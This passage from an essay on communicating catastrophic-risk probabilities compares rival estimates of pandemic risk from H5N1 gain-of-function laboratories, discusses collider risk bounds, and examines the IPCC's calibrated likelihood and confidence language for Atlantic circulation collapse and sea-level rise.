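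For comparison, Kent used a safety standard for nuclear waste. Britain's radiological protection board wanted the risk of certain accidents at waste sites, each likely to kill fewer than ten people, to stay below one in a million a year. Scaling that limit in proportion from five deaths to six billion gives about 10^-15 a year. Counting the people who would never be born lowers it to 10^-22, though Kent conceded that this step was controversial. He recommended more firmly that societies agree on an acceptable bound well before anyone proposes an experiment, and that people with no stake in the experiment debate it.

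Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd". Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk that an asteroid wipes out humanity, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out how many others die of natural causes.

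Daniel Rozell of Stony Brook University raised a better objection to using expected deaths in 2015, during the dispute over virus research. He observed that a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths and a 99.9% chance of one death have the same expected toll, although they are ethically different and call for different policies. That is true, but Kent's argument depends only on the claim that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of the expected number of deaths, which most people who dislike large risks will accept.

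### Two estimates of one accident

No physicist published a probability of disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but virologists and epidemiologists did so for gain-of-function research, and they argued over the figures. The avian influenza virus H5N1 has killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passes from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. Supporters said the work would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. Opponents feared that a laboratory accident would start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to prevent. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such experiments while it looked for a way to assess them.

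*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) gives an illustrative calculation. US laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens from 2004 to 2010 reported four staff infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years of work. That is a rate of at least 0.2% per laboratory per year. In published models, the chance that one infected worker sets off uncontrolled spread ranges from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

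They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, which comes to between about 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. Multiplying by the chance of a pandemic gives roughly 1,700 to 1.6 million expected deaths for each laboratory-year, close to the paper's 2,000 to 1.4 million. But the paper gives the low end of the death toll as 2 million, which cannot be right, since 0.01% of 2 million is 200, not 2,000. The mistake has little effect on the argument, but it is the kind of calculation error in a risk assessment that Ord and colleagues warned about, and Rozell copied it in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*.

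At a symposium in December 2014, Fouchier told Lipsitch, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." The next month he published his own numbers in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier 2015). He argued that his laboratory should not be judged by the general record, because its staff work in pairs, handle the virus inside airtight cabinets and are vaccinated against the strain in question.

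He began with the same US records. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate at less than one in 70,000 for each person-year. He then lowered it to less than one in 10 million to account for his laboratory's better containment, the vaccine and prompt treatment with antiviral drugs. With ten people allowed into the laboratory, he expected less than one infection every million years. He started from the same 5% to 60% chance of onward spread and lowered it because treated workers would shed less virus, quarantine would keep them from meeting anyone, and a virus adapted to ferrets should spread less well between people. He estimated that an escape with onward transmission would happen less than once every 33 billion years, a risk he called "negligible".

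### Where the factor of 40 million comes from

The two estimates for a single laboratory differ by a factor of about 40 million. Converting both into the same units shows how much each assumption contributes.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections taken from the US records | 4 | fewer than 1 | 4 |
| People per laboratory | about 34 (average in the records) | 10 | 3.4 |
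| Better containment | no adjustment | risk × 0.1 | 10 |
| Vaccine prevents infection | no adjustment | risk × 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | no adjustment | risk × 0.2 | 5 |
| Treated staff shed less virus | no adjustment | spread ÷ 100 | 100 |
| Quarantine | no adjustment | spread ÷ 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | no adjustment | spread ÷ 2 | 2 |

The records both sides started with account for very little of the gap between their estimates. Three round numbers, 10 for containment and 100 each for shedding and quarantine, account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier wrote that he did not know how much his containment measures helped and assumed a factor of at least ten.

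Lipsitch and Inglesby answered in the same issue, in their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015). They first objected to the zero. By the rule of three, no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, barely below the 0.2% they had used. That upper limit is too low, because the 2,044 includes laboratories that worked only with bacteria, or at other levels of containment. They also cited infections with viruses in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom.

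They argued that Fouchier had counted the protection from the vaccine and the drugs twice, since many of the workers in the US records had already been vaccinated or treated. When they multiplied the published effects of antiviral drugs and vaccines on shedding, they got a reduction of five to eight times, not 100. They accepted that a laboratory with better equipment deserved some credit, but wanted impartial assessors to decide how much.

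Their most damaging point concerns infections that nobody notices. Fouchier multiplied his safeguards together as though each would work or fail separately. But a worker who does not know that he is infected gets no antiviral drugs and does not go into quarantine, so those safeguards fail together. Rozell cites a study that put the chance of an undetected escape at 5% to 15%. The argument-error formula works here too, with "somebody notices" in place of "the argument is sound". Take Fouchier's own upper figure for the chance of spread from a noticed infection, 0.003%, and for an unnoticed one take the original 60%, halved as he proposed for a ferret virus. If 5% of infections go unnoticed, then

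0.00003 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.015

or 1.5%, which is 500 times his figure. This leaves out whatever the vaccine would do to reduce shedding, but that is worth a factor of two at most on Lipsitch and Inglesby's reading of the trials.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also had three accidents in 2014, involving anthrax, Ebola and H5N1, that no safety cabinet could have prevented. In each, staff sent material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or free of the dangerous strain. Fouchier later dismissed these accidents as irrelevant because none involved an engineered flu virus in a laboratory like his or led to an infection. His critics thought they showed how safety procedures fail in general. More calculation will not settle this disagreement, because it is about which cases are comparable.

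Fouchier had a reasonable case that the death toll would be lower. Doctors never see many mild infections, so the true fatality rate of H5N1 may be well below 60%, and none of the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air died. But there were only six of those ferrets, and Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that six survivors are compatible with a fatality rate of up to 46%. They added that if results in ferrets are a poor guide to people, the research loses much of its value as a warning system. If only one altered strain in four were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still thought exceptionally high, and three out of four warnings to health officials would be false alarms.

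In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015), of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, accepted for the sake of argument Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million for each laboratory-year. If 30 laboratories did such work for ten years, the chance of at least one infection would be 0.03%. With a 10% chance that an infection becomes a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it does, the expected toll is 4,200, or 14 deaths a year for each laboratory. But the 10% is Klotz's number, and Fouchier's corresponding figures are thousands of times smaller, so the result shows only that a low infection rate alone cannot make the work safe. In his reply, Fouchier stood by his estimate and, by Rozell's account, objected that Klotz had offered no scientific justification for a higher one.

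Lipsitch and Inglesby closed by citing Ord and colleagues, and their objection is hard to answer. The lowest of the critics' estimates was one pandemic in 10,000 laboratory-years. Anyone who gives even a 1% chance that this estimate is right must put the risk at one in a million or more for each laboratory-year. Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years makes no difference to that minimum. He could argue that one in a million is low enough, but he would then need to defend that figure instead of the much smaller one he published.

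### Relative risk

To settle the matter, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, paid for an independent study. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific won the $1.1 million contract in March 2015, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research that could be misused, wrote the study's framework. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) told the board that his team spent eight months on the study and split it into three parts. The team used fully quantitative methods only for the risk of accidents. It used partly quantitative methods for the risk of theft or deliberate misuse, and assessed the benefits separately.

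Gryphon compared each altered virus with its natural counterpart and reported the change in risk. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that it did so because nobody had collected the data needed for an absolute estimate. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* makes the same point about Gryphon's method. The chain of events from accident to pandemic is easy to write down, but records of what laboratories do and how often they fail are incomplete. Past records are also an uncertain guide to the future, because safety equipment has improved and new laboratories have opened under other regulators.

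Comparing the two viruses avoids some of this difficulty because any unknown that affects both equally cancels out. Suppose a change to a virus raises the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic from 5% to 20%. The risk quadruples whether staff become infected at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate or at Fouchier's, so the two sides could agree on the ratio without settling any of their disagreements in the table above. But at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate the pandemic risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,500 for each laboratory-year, and at Fouchier's from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 5 million. Anyone deciding whether to allow the work would want to know which rate is right. The ratio can also mislead if the change affects the safeguards, for example by making the existing vaccine ineffective.

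How dangerous an altered virus looks also depends on the virus it is compared with. It can look alarming compared with a bird flu that hardly spreads among people, but unremarkable compared with the 1918 pandemic strain, which killed tens of millions. Casagrande discussed using the 1918 strain as the comparison when he spoke to the US National Academy of Sciences in February 2016.

The advisory board finished its recommendations on 24 May 2016. Its working group's draft, NSABB (2016), describes Gryphon's study as one input among several, alongside a separate ethical analysis. The board did not choose between the rival absolute estimates, and it did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, as Kent had asked. It decided that only a small share of gain-of-function experiments needed extra scrutiny. An experiment qualified if scientists could reasonably anticipate that it would produce a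 pathogen "likely" to spread widely among people and "likely" to be highly virulent. The board attached no probability to either "likely", even though its decision followed a long argument about numbers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces how this definition fits into US policy since 2012.

### False precision

Rozell thought people were expecting too much from risk calculations. The two sides disagreed about which method to use and what counted as evidence, and they measured risk in different units. Rozell argued that where data are scarce and values differ, putting a number on a subjective quantity "only engenders suspicion". He preferred to use risk assessment to find safer experimental designs, such as working with less dangerous strains. Kawaoka had accepted that safer techniques could replace some of the research.

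The history of nuclear weapons supports him. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and showed from established physics that it would not. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would go ahead only if the chance of global catastrophe was at most three in a million, and that the calculated figure had come out slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that might have produced that figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Michelangelo Mangano gave a similarly doubtful figure for CERN's collider, but his was too small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, he spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10^-40, a figure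 that could matter only if the chance of an error in the physics were also close to 10^-40.

People usually defend giving numbers on the grounds that a choice has to be made anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that doing nothing is also an option with risks. A funding agency that refuses to estimate the probability that an experiment will cause a pandemic must still decide whether to fund the experiment. Its decision implies some judgement of the odds, which nobody outside the agency can see.

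Nobody could check Compton's and Mangano's figures because they came without any working, but the influenza estimates included it. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that their numbers "should be discussed, challenged, and modified", and Fouchier did so within weeks. His critics could then point to the two factors of 100 and ask where they came from, which they could not have done if he had written only that the risk was negligible. A panel can avoid giving a false impression of precision by giving a range. A range from 33 billion years to a thousand is very wide, but it reflects how far apart the experts were, and the table shows which measurements would narrow it, beginning with how often staff become infected without anyone noticing.

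Publishing the working helps only if outsiders have time to go through it. Gryphon's report was about a thousand pages long. Klotz (2015) had less than a month to comment on it, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* covers only the chapter on accidents.

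## Using a fixed scale of likelihood and confidence: the IPCC and the Atlantic circulation

A body with hundreds of authors may describe the same likelihood as "unlikely" in one chapter and "possible" in another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for 195 governments, deals with this by giving its authors a fixed list of words and publishing what each one means. Such a list is an example of calibrated language.

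Readers have to learn the list only once, and can then compare chapters written by different people or reports written years apart. For example, the Fifth Assessment Report (2013) gave a "likely" range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The Sixth Assessment Report (2021) gave a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4.0°C, as an IPCC figure shows. Because "likely" meant the same thing both times, readers can see that the range halved in width and its low end rose by 1°C. They could not make that kind of comparison between the European food panel's two verdicts on E171.

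### How the two scales work

The IPCC took about 20 years to agree on a common approach to expressing uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge book on the organisation, only the physical scientists used calibrated language in the first report, and as late as 2007 each of the three working groups could choose its own method. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) describes an embarrassing error in the 2007 report, which gave a probability of 90% to 100% that the Himalayan glaciers would melt completely by 2035. The intended date was about three centuries later, but the calibrated wording made the slip look like a careful judgement. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC's procedures and recommended that authors give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes, and only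 when they had enough evidence.

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, responded with two separate scales for all three groups. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
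| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an event with a 0.5% chance counts as exceptionally unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely. Mastrandrea and colleagues call the boundaries "fuzzy" and tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know.

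Confidence describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use these two ratings to judge their confidence on a five-level scale from very low to very high. Confidence should rise with both ratings, but there is no formula, so two teams with the same ratings could reasonably choose different levels. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings instead of a confidence level.

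IPCC authors should assign a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they can then leave the confidence level unstated. When an IPCC report says "very unlikely" without stating a confidence level, it therefore implies that the evidence is good. This rule stops authors from presenting guesses as likelihoods, but it also means they cannot give a probability for any harm they understand poorly.

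Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to explain in the chapter how they reached each rating. They suggest that each author write down a personal judgement before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

### From "very unlikely" to "medium confidence"

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation carries warm water north from the tropics and cold water back south. Keating's *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?* explains that it keeps Europe warm and helps to control rainfall around the world. The water sinks in the far north because it is cold and salty. Rain and melting ice dilute it, so it sinks less readily and the circulation slows. A slower circulation brings less salt north, which slows it further. Beyond some threshold this process might continue by itself until the circulation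 had almost stopped, which makes it a possible tipping point. According to the former IPCC co-chair Thomas Stocker, scientists have known of the possibility since 1961, when a simple model of the deep ocean first produced a sudden change of state. His talk is summarised in *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), the report of a workshop that the IPCC held in Paris in November 2025 with the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates climate research internationally.

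In the Fifth Assessment Report, IPCC authors called a collapse of the Atlantic circulation during this century "very unlikely". Even with a calibrated vocabulary, they wrote that a collapse in later centuries "cannot be excluded" if warming was large and sustained. In the Sixth, they had "medium confidence that there will not be an abrupt collapse before 2100". *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) explains that the earlier authors had relied on the absence of collapses in model projections, whereas the later ones judged that model errors might considerably affect how the simulated circulation responds to fresh water.

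The Fifth Assessment Report put the chance of a collapse by 2100 at no more than about 10%, and the guidance implied high confidence in that limit. Somebody planning European farming or heating could multiply 10% by the cost of a collapse to get an upper bound on the expected loss. But they could not tell whether the IPCC had 9% in mind or one in a million. The IPCC could have written "extremely unlikely", which means at most 5%. Its choice not to suggests that it was unwilling to go that low, but that is only a guess about its reasons.

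The Sixth Assessment wording sets no upper limit on the probability of a collapse. Mastrandrea and colleagues say readers should not treat confidence as a probability, so "medium confidence" that there will be no collapse does not imply any particular chance of one. Readers can easily make this mistake because the IPCC's 2007 scale defined "medium" confidence as about 5 chances in 10 of being correct. A reader who remembered that scale would conclude that a collapse was as likely as not.

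What the reader can infer is that the authors no longer thought the evidence good enough for a likelihood. That is useful to know, but it is easy to mistake for news that a collapse had become more probable. The newer models all showed the circulation weakening, but none showed it collapsing fully by 2100. Trust in the models had fallen, and this by itself can raise the risk that a careful reader should assume. Suppose the chance of a collapse this century is 5% if the models handle fresh water correctly and 30% if they don't, and that there is a 70% chance that they do. The argument-error formula gives

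0.05 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.125

or 12.5%, which is too high for "very unlikely". These figures are invented, but doubts of this kind are a good reason to withdraw the old wording.

Without breaking any rules, the IPCC could have told readers both the modelled risk of a collapse and the reason to doubt it. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to rate a finding separately from the assumptions it depends on. Following that advice, the IPCC could have said that a collapse before 2100 was very unlikely if the models respond correctly to fresh water, and that it had only medium confidence that they do.

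### What the newer research adds

Scientists have measured the circulation directly only since the 2000s. *Shutdown* (climatetippingpoints.info, 2023) cites evidence that the circulation may have weakened by about 15% in 50 years, but that figure depends on uncertain reconstructions. Participants at the Paris workshop found the observational record too short to separate a long-term trend from natural swings, which can hide an approaching tipping point. Current climate models also leave out the interaction between ice sheets and ocean circulation and do not capture some important small-scale ocean processes.

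Research published in 2025 gave differing results. Jonathan Baker of Britain's Met Office and his co-authors found that the circulation weakened but survived in 34 models under extreme climate change, because the Southern Ocean sustained it, according to Scimex's *Atlantic Ocean currents that help regulate global temperatures may withstand future warming*. Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that run past 2100, some to 2500. Under high emissions, the overturning below the ocean's surface layer fell in every model to less than 6 million cubic metres of water per second, compared with a total of about 20 million around 2000. The same happened in some simulations with intermediate or low emissions. In all these cases, deep mixing in the northern seas had already collapsed around the middle of this century.

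The Sixth Assessment finding could therefore be correct and still mislead. If the circulation fades out after 2100 because mixing failed in 2050, no collapse will have happened before 2100, but a government that relied on the finding might have missed its last chance to act. The scale cannot fix this, because the problem is the choice of date, and a rating applies only to the outcome as the report defines it.

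The word "collapse" causes a similar problem. Lee de Mora, a marine modeller at Plymouth Marine Laboratory, told Science Media Centre UK that the standard models did not project a fall to zero at any level of warming. Drijfhout and colleagues treat a very weak circulation as a shutdown even if winds keep some shallow water moving. So part of the disagreement is about how weak the circulation has to be before it counts as collapsed. Participants in Paris also criticised the IPCC's definition of "abrupt", which compares a change with the typical rate in the system's history, because it can mean anything from days to centuries, depending on the system. They proposed calling a change abrupt when the response speeds up out of proportion to whatever is driving it.

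Meanwhile the warnings have become stronger. James Palmer of New Zealand's Ministry for the Environment told the workshop by video that tipping points and similar events were now "looming realities". Other participants, discussing how to explain these events to the public, listed "How likely are they to happen?" among their big unanswered questions. A minister who checks Palmer's claim against the Sixth Assessment Report will find no probability for an Atlantic collapse this century.

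### Ranges too wide for rare disasters

The IPCC uses "unlikely" for any probability from 0 to 33%. The term covers both a one in three chance of losing the Atlantic circulation, which would be a reason for emergency measures, and a one in a million chance, which would warrant little attention. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues point out the same problem with "likely". They ask who would board a plane with a 66% to 100% chance of crashing, and whether anyone would care about the upper figure.

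The problem is worst at the bottom of the scale, where the smallest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%. Two rival estimates of the risk from one influenza laboratory were millions of times apart, yet both fall in this category, as does the destruction of the Earth by a particle collider. The scale suits questions such as how much the world will warm, where most of the interesting probabilities are large. For an outcome that could kill millions, readers mostly need to know whether the probability is closer to 1% or to one in a billion.

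Defenders can reply that the words were meant as a minimum. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full probability distribution or a narrower range, such as 90–95%, whenever the evidence allows. They also ask authors to report on improbable but severe outcomes, with numbers where possible. In practice, authors often give only the word. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues want the numbers printed beside the words, which would at least stop readers from supplying their own.

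### Two scales that people mix up

IPCC authors do not always separate likelihood from confidence. The Fifth Assessment Report described warming above 2°C in its lowest emissions scenario as "unlikely (medium confidence)", although the guidance reserves likelihood for findings with high confidence. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, studied three later IPCC special reports and interviewed authors. The framework had not changed since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear.

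In Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014), the writer Jon Turney discussed an IPCC summary which stated that the warming needed to trigger tipping points remained uncertain, but that the risk of crossing several increases with temperature. The statement ended with "(medium confidence)", and Turney could not tell whether this rating covered the uncertainty about thresholds or only the increase in risk. He compared it with a joint report by Britain's Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences, which stated that major abrupt changes were considered unlikely this century but that, as warming increased, they "cannot be ruled out". That is easier to read, but the academies gave no percentages for "unlikely" in that passage, and "cannot be ruled out" has the same ambiguities as in the case of E171.

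Government delegates can make the same mistake. *Uncertainty* recounts that when delegates approved the summary of the Sixth Assessment's physical science volume in 2021, Saudi Arabia's representative argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely", not "very likely". But in that passage 50% was the share of the warming that greenhouse gases had caused, and "very likely" was the probability that their share was at least that large.

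The statistician David Spiegelhalter told Turney he had "a lot of sympathy" with the attempt to report both probabilities and confidence in the evidence. James Painter, who studies how journalists cover climate risk, told him he thought tipping points were a good example of why both are needed. Policymakers may ignore an event if they hear only that its probability is low, but may take notice if they also hear that scientists are highly confident its effects would be severe. Painter is right that a single scale cannot express this. But his example works because the confidence applies to the consequences, whereas in the Atlantic finding it applied to whether the event would happen.

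### Do the authors lean towards caution?

In 2013 Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists "err on the side of least drama", meaning that they tend to understate the effects of climate change. Scientists lose credibility at once if they raise a false alarm, but may not hear about a missed danger for decades. Mastrandrea and colleagues acknowledge that authors can word a finding to avoid either false alarms or missed dangers, and that each wording emphasises different information.

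Herrando-Pérez and colleagues tried to measure the caution. They counted 1,979 ratings of confidence and 1,212 of likelihood, 3,191 in all, in the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were low to medium, and 58% of the likelihood ratings were "likely" or "unlikely". The most certain terms, such as "virtually certain", never made up more than 8%. They called the tone "remarkably conservative" compared with the overwhelming agreement among scientists that people are changing the climate.

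The count does not show that the authors were too cautious. IPCC authors may state their firmest findings as plain facts, without a rating, so the count leaves out the conclusions on which scientists agree most. Many "likely" ratings also apply to ranges, such as 1.5°C to 4.5°C, whose width the authors chose to fit the word. Whether they understated the danger depends on how the climate actually changes. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues cite research suggesting that warming by 2100 will be 15% greater than the IPCC projected, but this is also a projection.

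IPCC authors face pressure over how they express certainty. Opponents of climate policy search the reports for doubtful ratings and use them to argue that the science is weak, which may make authors more careful to avoid anything that looks alarmist. Delegates add to the pressure when they review each summary line by line before approving it. In 2021 Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence on human influence. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the session, answered that it was a statement of fact, and the word stayed in after a compromise on what it applied to. Germany, by contrast, asked why the authors called it only "virtually certain" that land would go on warming more than the ocean. They answered that natural variability could mask the difference for a time.

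Fixed definitions help authors in such arguments because they can point to a published rule instead of defending each adjective. But *Uncertainty* cites Janzwood's finding that authors anticipate these arguments and may leave contentious information out of the summary. Counting the ratings in a summary cannot reveal warnings that were left out.

The Atlantic finding gives the critics some support. For years the IPCC called a collapse very unlikely because the models did not show one, and it dropped that wording after looking harder at the models' errors. The earlier statement was overconfident and too reassuring. But the same ratings let the IPCC retreat from it in a way that anyone can see by comparing the two reports.

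### The rules for the next report

In early 2026, the IPCC was still using its 2010 guidance for the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7), which is in preparation. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written for a February workshop on assessment methods, cites that guidance as the basis for confidence ratings. The document suggests adding more detailed guidance for particular kinds of evidence, and draws on GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence on grounds such as bias and imprecision. It advises against using artificial intelligence to assign the ratings, partly because general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident.

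Michael Mastrandrea, lead author of the 2010 guidance, is among those who want to update it. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a 2026 preprint he wrote with Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, argues that authors find the framework hard to apply and that others cannot replicate the resulting judgements. It proposes a revised version for research on climate policy.

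Outside experts reviewed the first draft of the report's physical science volume between 10 August and 2 October 2026, on the timetable that the IPCC (2026) announced in July. For the first time, the volume has a chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points. The chapter's title includes "low-likelihood", which participants in Paris wanted to drop because it implies that somebody has worked out the likelihood. The WCRP is preparing a separate assessment to inform the chapter, and its authors aim to estimate how likely such events are at different levels of warming. They were considering a formal survey of experts to avoid overconfidence. If they do the survey, the IPCC's authors may again have a probability of an Atlantic collapse to consider, this time one that reflects the experts' doubts about the models.

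## Describing the outcome without giving a likelihood: sea level and tipping points

The summary for policymakers in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) says that a sea-level rise "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150" under very high emissions "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes", as quoted by RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. Deep uncertainty means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. The IPCC had low confidence in these figures and gave them no probability. Its likely range for the same emissions was much lower, at 0.63 to 1.01 m by 2100 and 0.98 to 1.88 m by 2150, according to ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, a summary by a group that campaigns on ice and snow.

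Some scientists and philosophers think expert bodies should do roughly this: describe a severe but plausible outcome, explain its mechanism and consequences, and state that nobody has assessed its probability. They argue that a probability based on almost no evidence misleads people, but that leaving out an outcome because the body cannot give odds hides it from those who most need to know, such as engineers deciding how high to build a coastal power station. Readers of the sea-level sentence learn how large the rise might be, by when, under what emissions, and why the experts are unsure, while readers of the European panel's sentence about E171 learned only what kind of harm was in question.

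### How the ice could go

The Antarctic Environments Portal explains that Antarctica has so far contributed less to sea level rise than mountain glaciers or Greenland have, but accounts for most of the uncertainty about future rise. Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock that is below sea level. Floating ice shelves around its edge hold back the ice behind them.

Warm seawater thins these shelves from below, and meltwater on top can run into cracks and split the shelves apart. The ice behind then flows faster. In much of West Antarctica the rock slopes downwards inland, so as the edge of the ice retreats it stands in deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. If the edge becomes a tall enough cliff, it may collapse under its own weight and expose a taller cliff behind it, a process called marine ice cliff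 instability.

The IPCC found limited evidence and low agreement about the collapse of ice cliffs, and the projections that included it came from a single model of Antarctica. In the chapter behind the summary, the IPCC described how these processes, together with faster ice loss from Greenland, could add more than a metre to sea level rise by 2100 under high emissions.

### The odds the IPCC gave before

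The IPCC's earlier attempts to give a likelihood are a good argument for leaving one out. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, trace the wording back to the first report in 1990, when IPCC authors called a rapid disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet within a century "unlikely". In 1995 they said that a lack of knowledge limited their ability to quantify the risk, but in the next sentence they called the likelihood low. In 2001 they called a major loss of ice during the 21st century "very unlikely" and described this view as widely agreed.

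Satellites and field teams then recorded changes in the ice sheets that existing models could not explain, and in 2007 the authors said that they could not assess the likelihood. If the ice holds until 2100, "very unlikely" will look right, but the authors did not have the evidence to say it. The glaciologist John Mercer had described the uncertainty better in 1978, when he warned of a possible disaster and wrote that there was no way of knowing whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

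Dropping the likelihood caused problems too. The main table in the 2007 summary left out rapid changes in ice flow, and the text beside it said that "larger values cannot be excluded". The IPCC had estimated that faster flow might add as much as 17 cm, but did not include this in its totals. Some observers called the refusal to give a likely range courageous. Others thought that including only some ice processes would confuse people. Kopp and colleagues suspect that some users planned only for the numbers in the table.

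In 2013 the IPCC again gave a likely range, with a caveat that a collapse of the parts of Antarctica below sea level could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that relied on these figures and had no IPCC author to interpret them. Four treated the likely range as having a 90% probability, although the IPCC had meant about 66%. Four also tried to allow for extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as its reason. Five assessments is a small sample, but specialists wrote them, and the caveat seems to have made little impression on them even though the IPCC had repeated it in its text and tables.

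### Putting the warning in the graph

Several of Kopp's co-authors worked on the 2021 sea-level chapter and wanted the warning to be harder to miss. The chapter team produced four probability distributions for the rise by 2100, which differed in how they represented the ice sheets. Two came from large groups of ice-sheet models, one from the model with collapsing ice cliffs, and one from a formal survey of expert opinion.

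The team combined the methods in a probability box, or p-box, which shows how far the methods disagree. If one method puts the 83rd percentile at 0.9 m, giving a 17% chance of a higher rise, and another puts it at 1.6 m, the box runs from 0.9 to 1.6 m at that percentile. The team made a narrow box from the two groups of ice-sheet models, in which they had medium confidence, and took their likely range from it. They made a wider box from all four methods, in which they had low confidence, and attached no likelihood to it.

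The summary's graph shows the likely ranges as shaded bands, with a dashed curve rising steeply above them. The curve follows the 83rd percentile of the wider box under very high emissions, so at least one of the four methods gives a 17% chance that the sea will rise even further. The authors did not endorse that 17%, but they labelled the curve "low-likelihood", which suggests they had calculated the odds and found them small.

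The graph also leaves a gap for planners. The team could produce the wider box only for low and very high emissions, because too little research existed on the levels in between, which is where current policies lead. Under low emissions the unstable ice added relatively little. Readers can't tell from the chapter at what level of emissions a 2 m rise becomes a serious concern, and people repeating the finding can easily drop the condition that emissions are very high. ICCI wrote at one point that 5 m could not be ruled out "under high emissions", but the IPCC treats "high" and "very high" as different scenarios.

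### Possibilities and storylines

The philosopher Gregor Betz examined the theory behind this kind of reporting in a 2010 paper on worst cases. If scientists report only what they have shown to be possible, for example because it happened in the past or in a trustworthy model, they will miss dangers that nobody has modelled yet. The IPCC took this approach in the 1990s, when its sea-level tables left out rapid ice loss. But if scientists report everything they have not shown to be impossible, they will never finish. Betz proposes separating outcomes that scientists have shown to be consistent with what they know from those that somebody has described but nobody has confirmed as possible or refuted.

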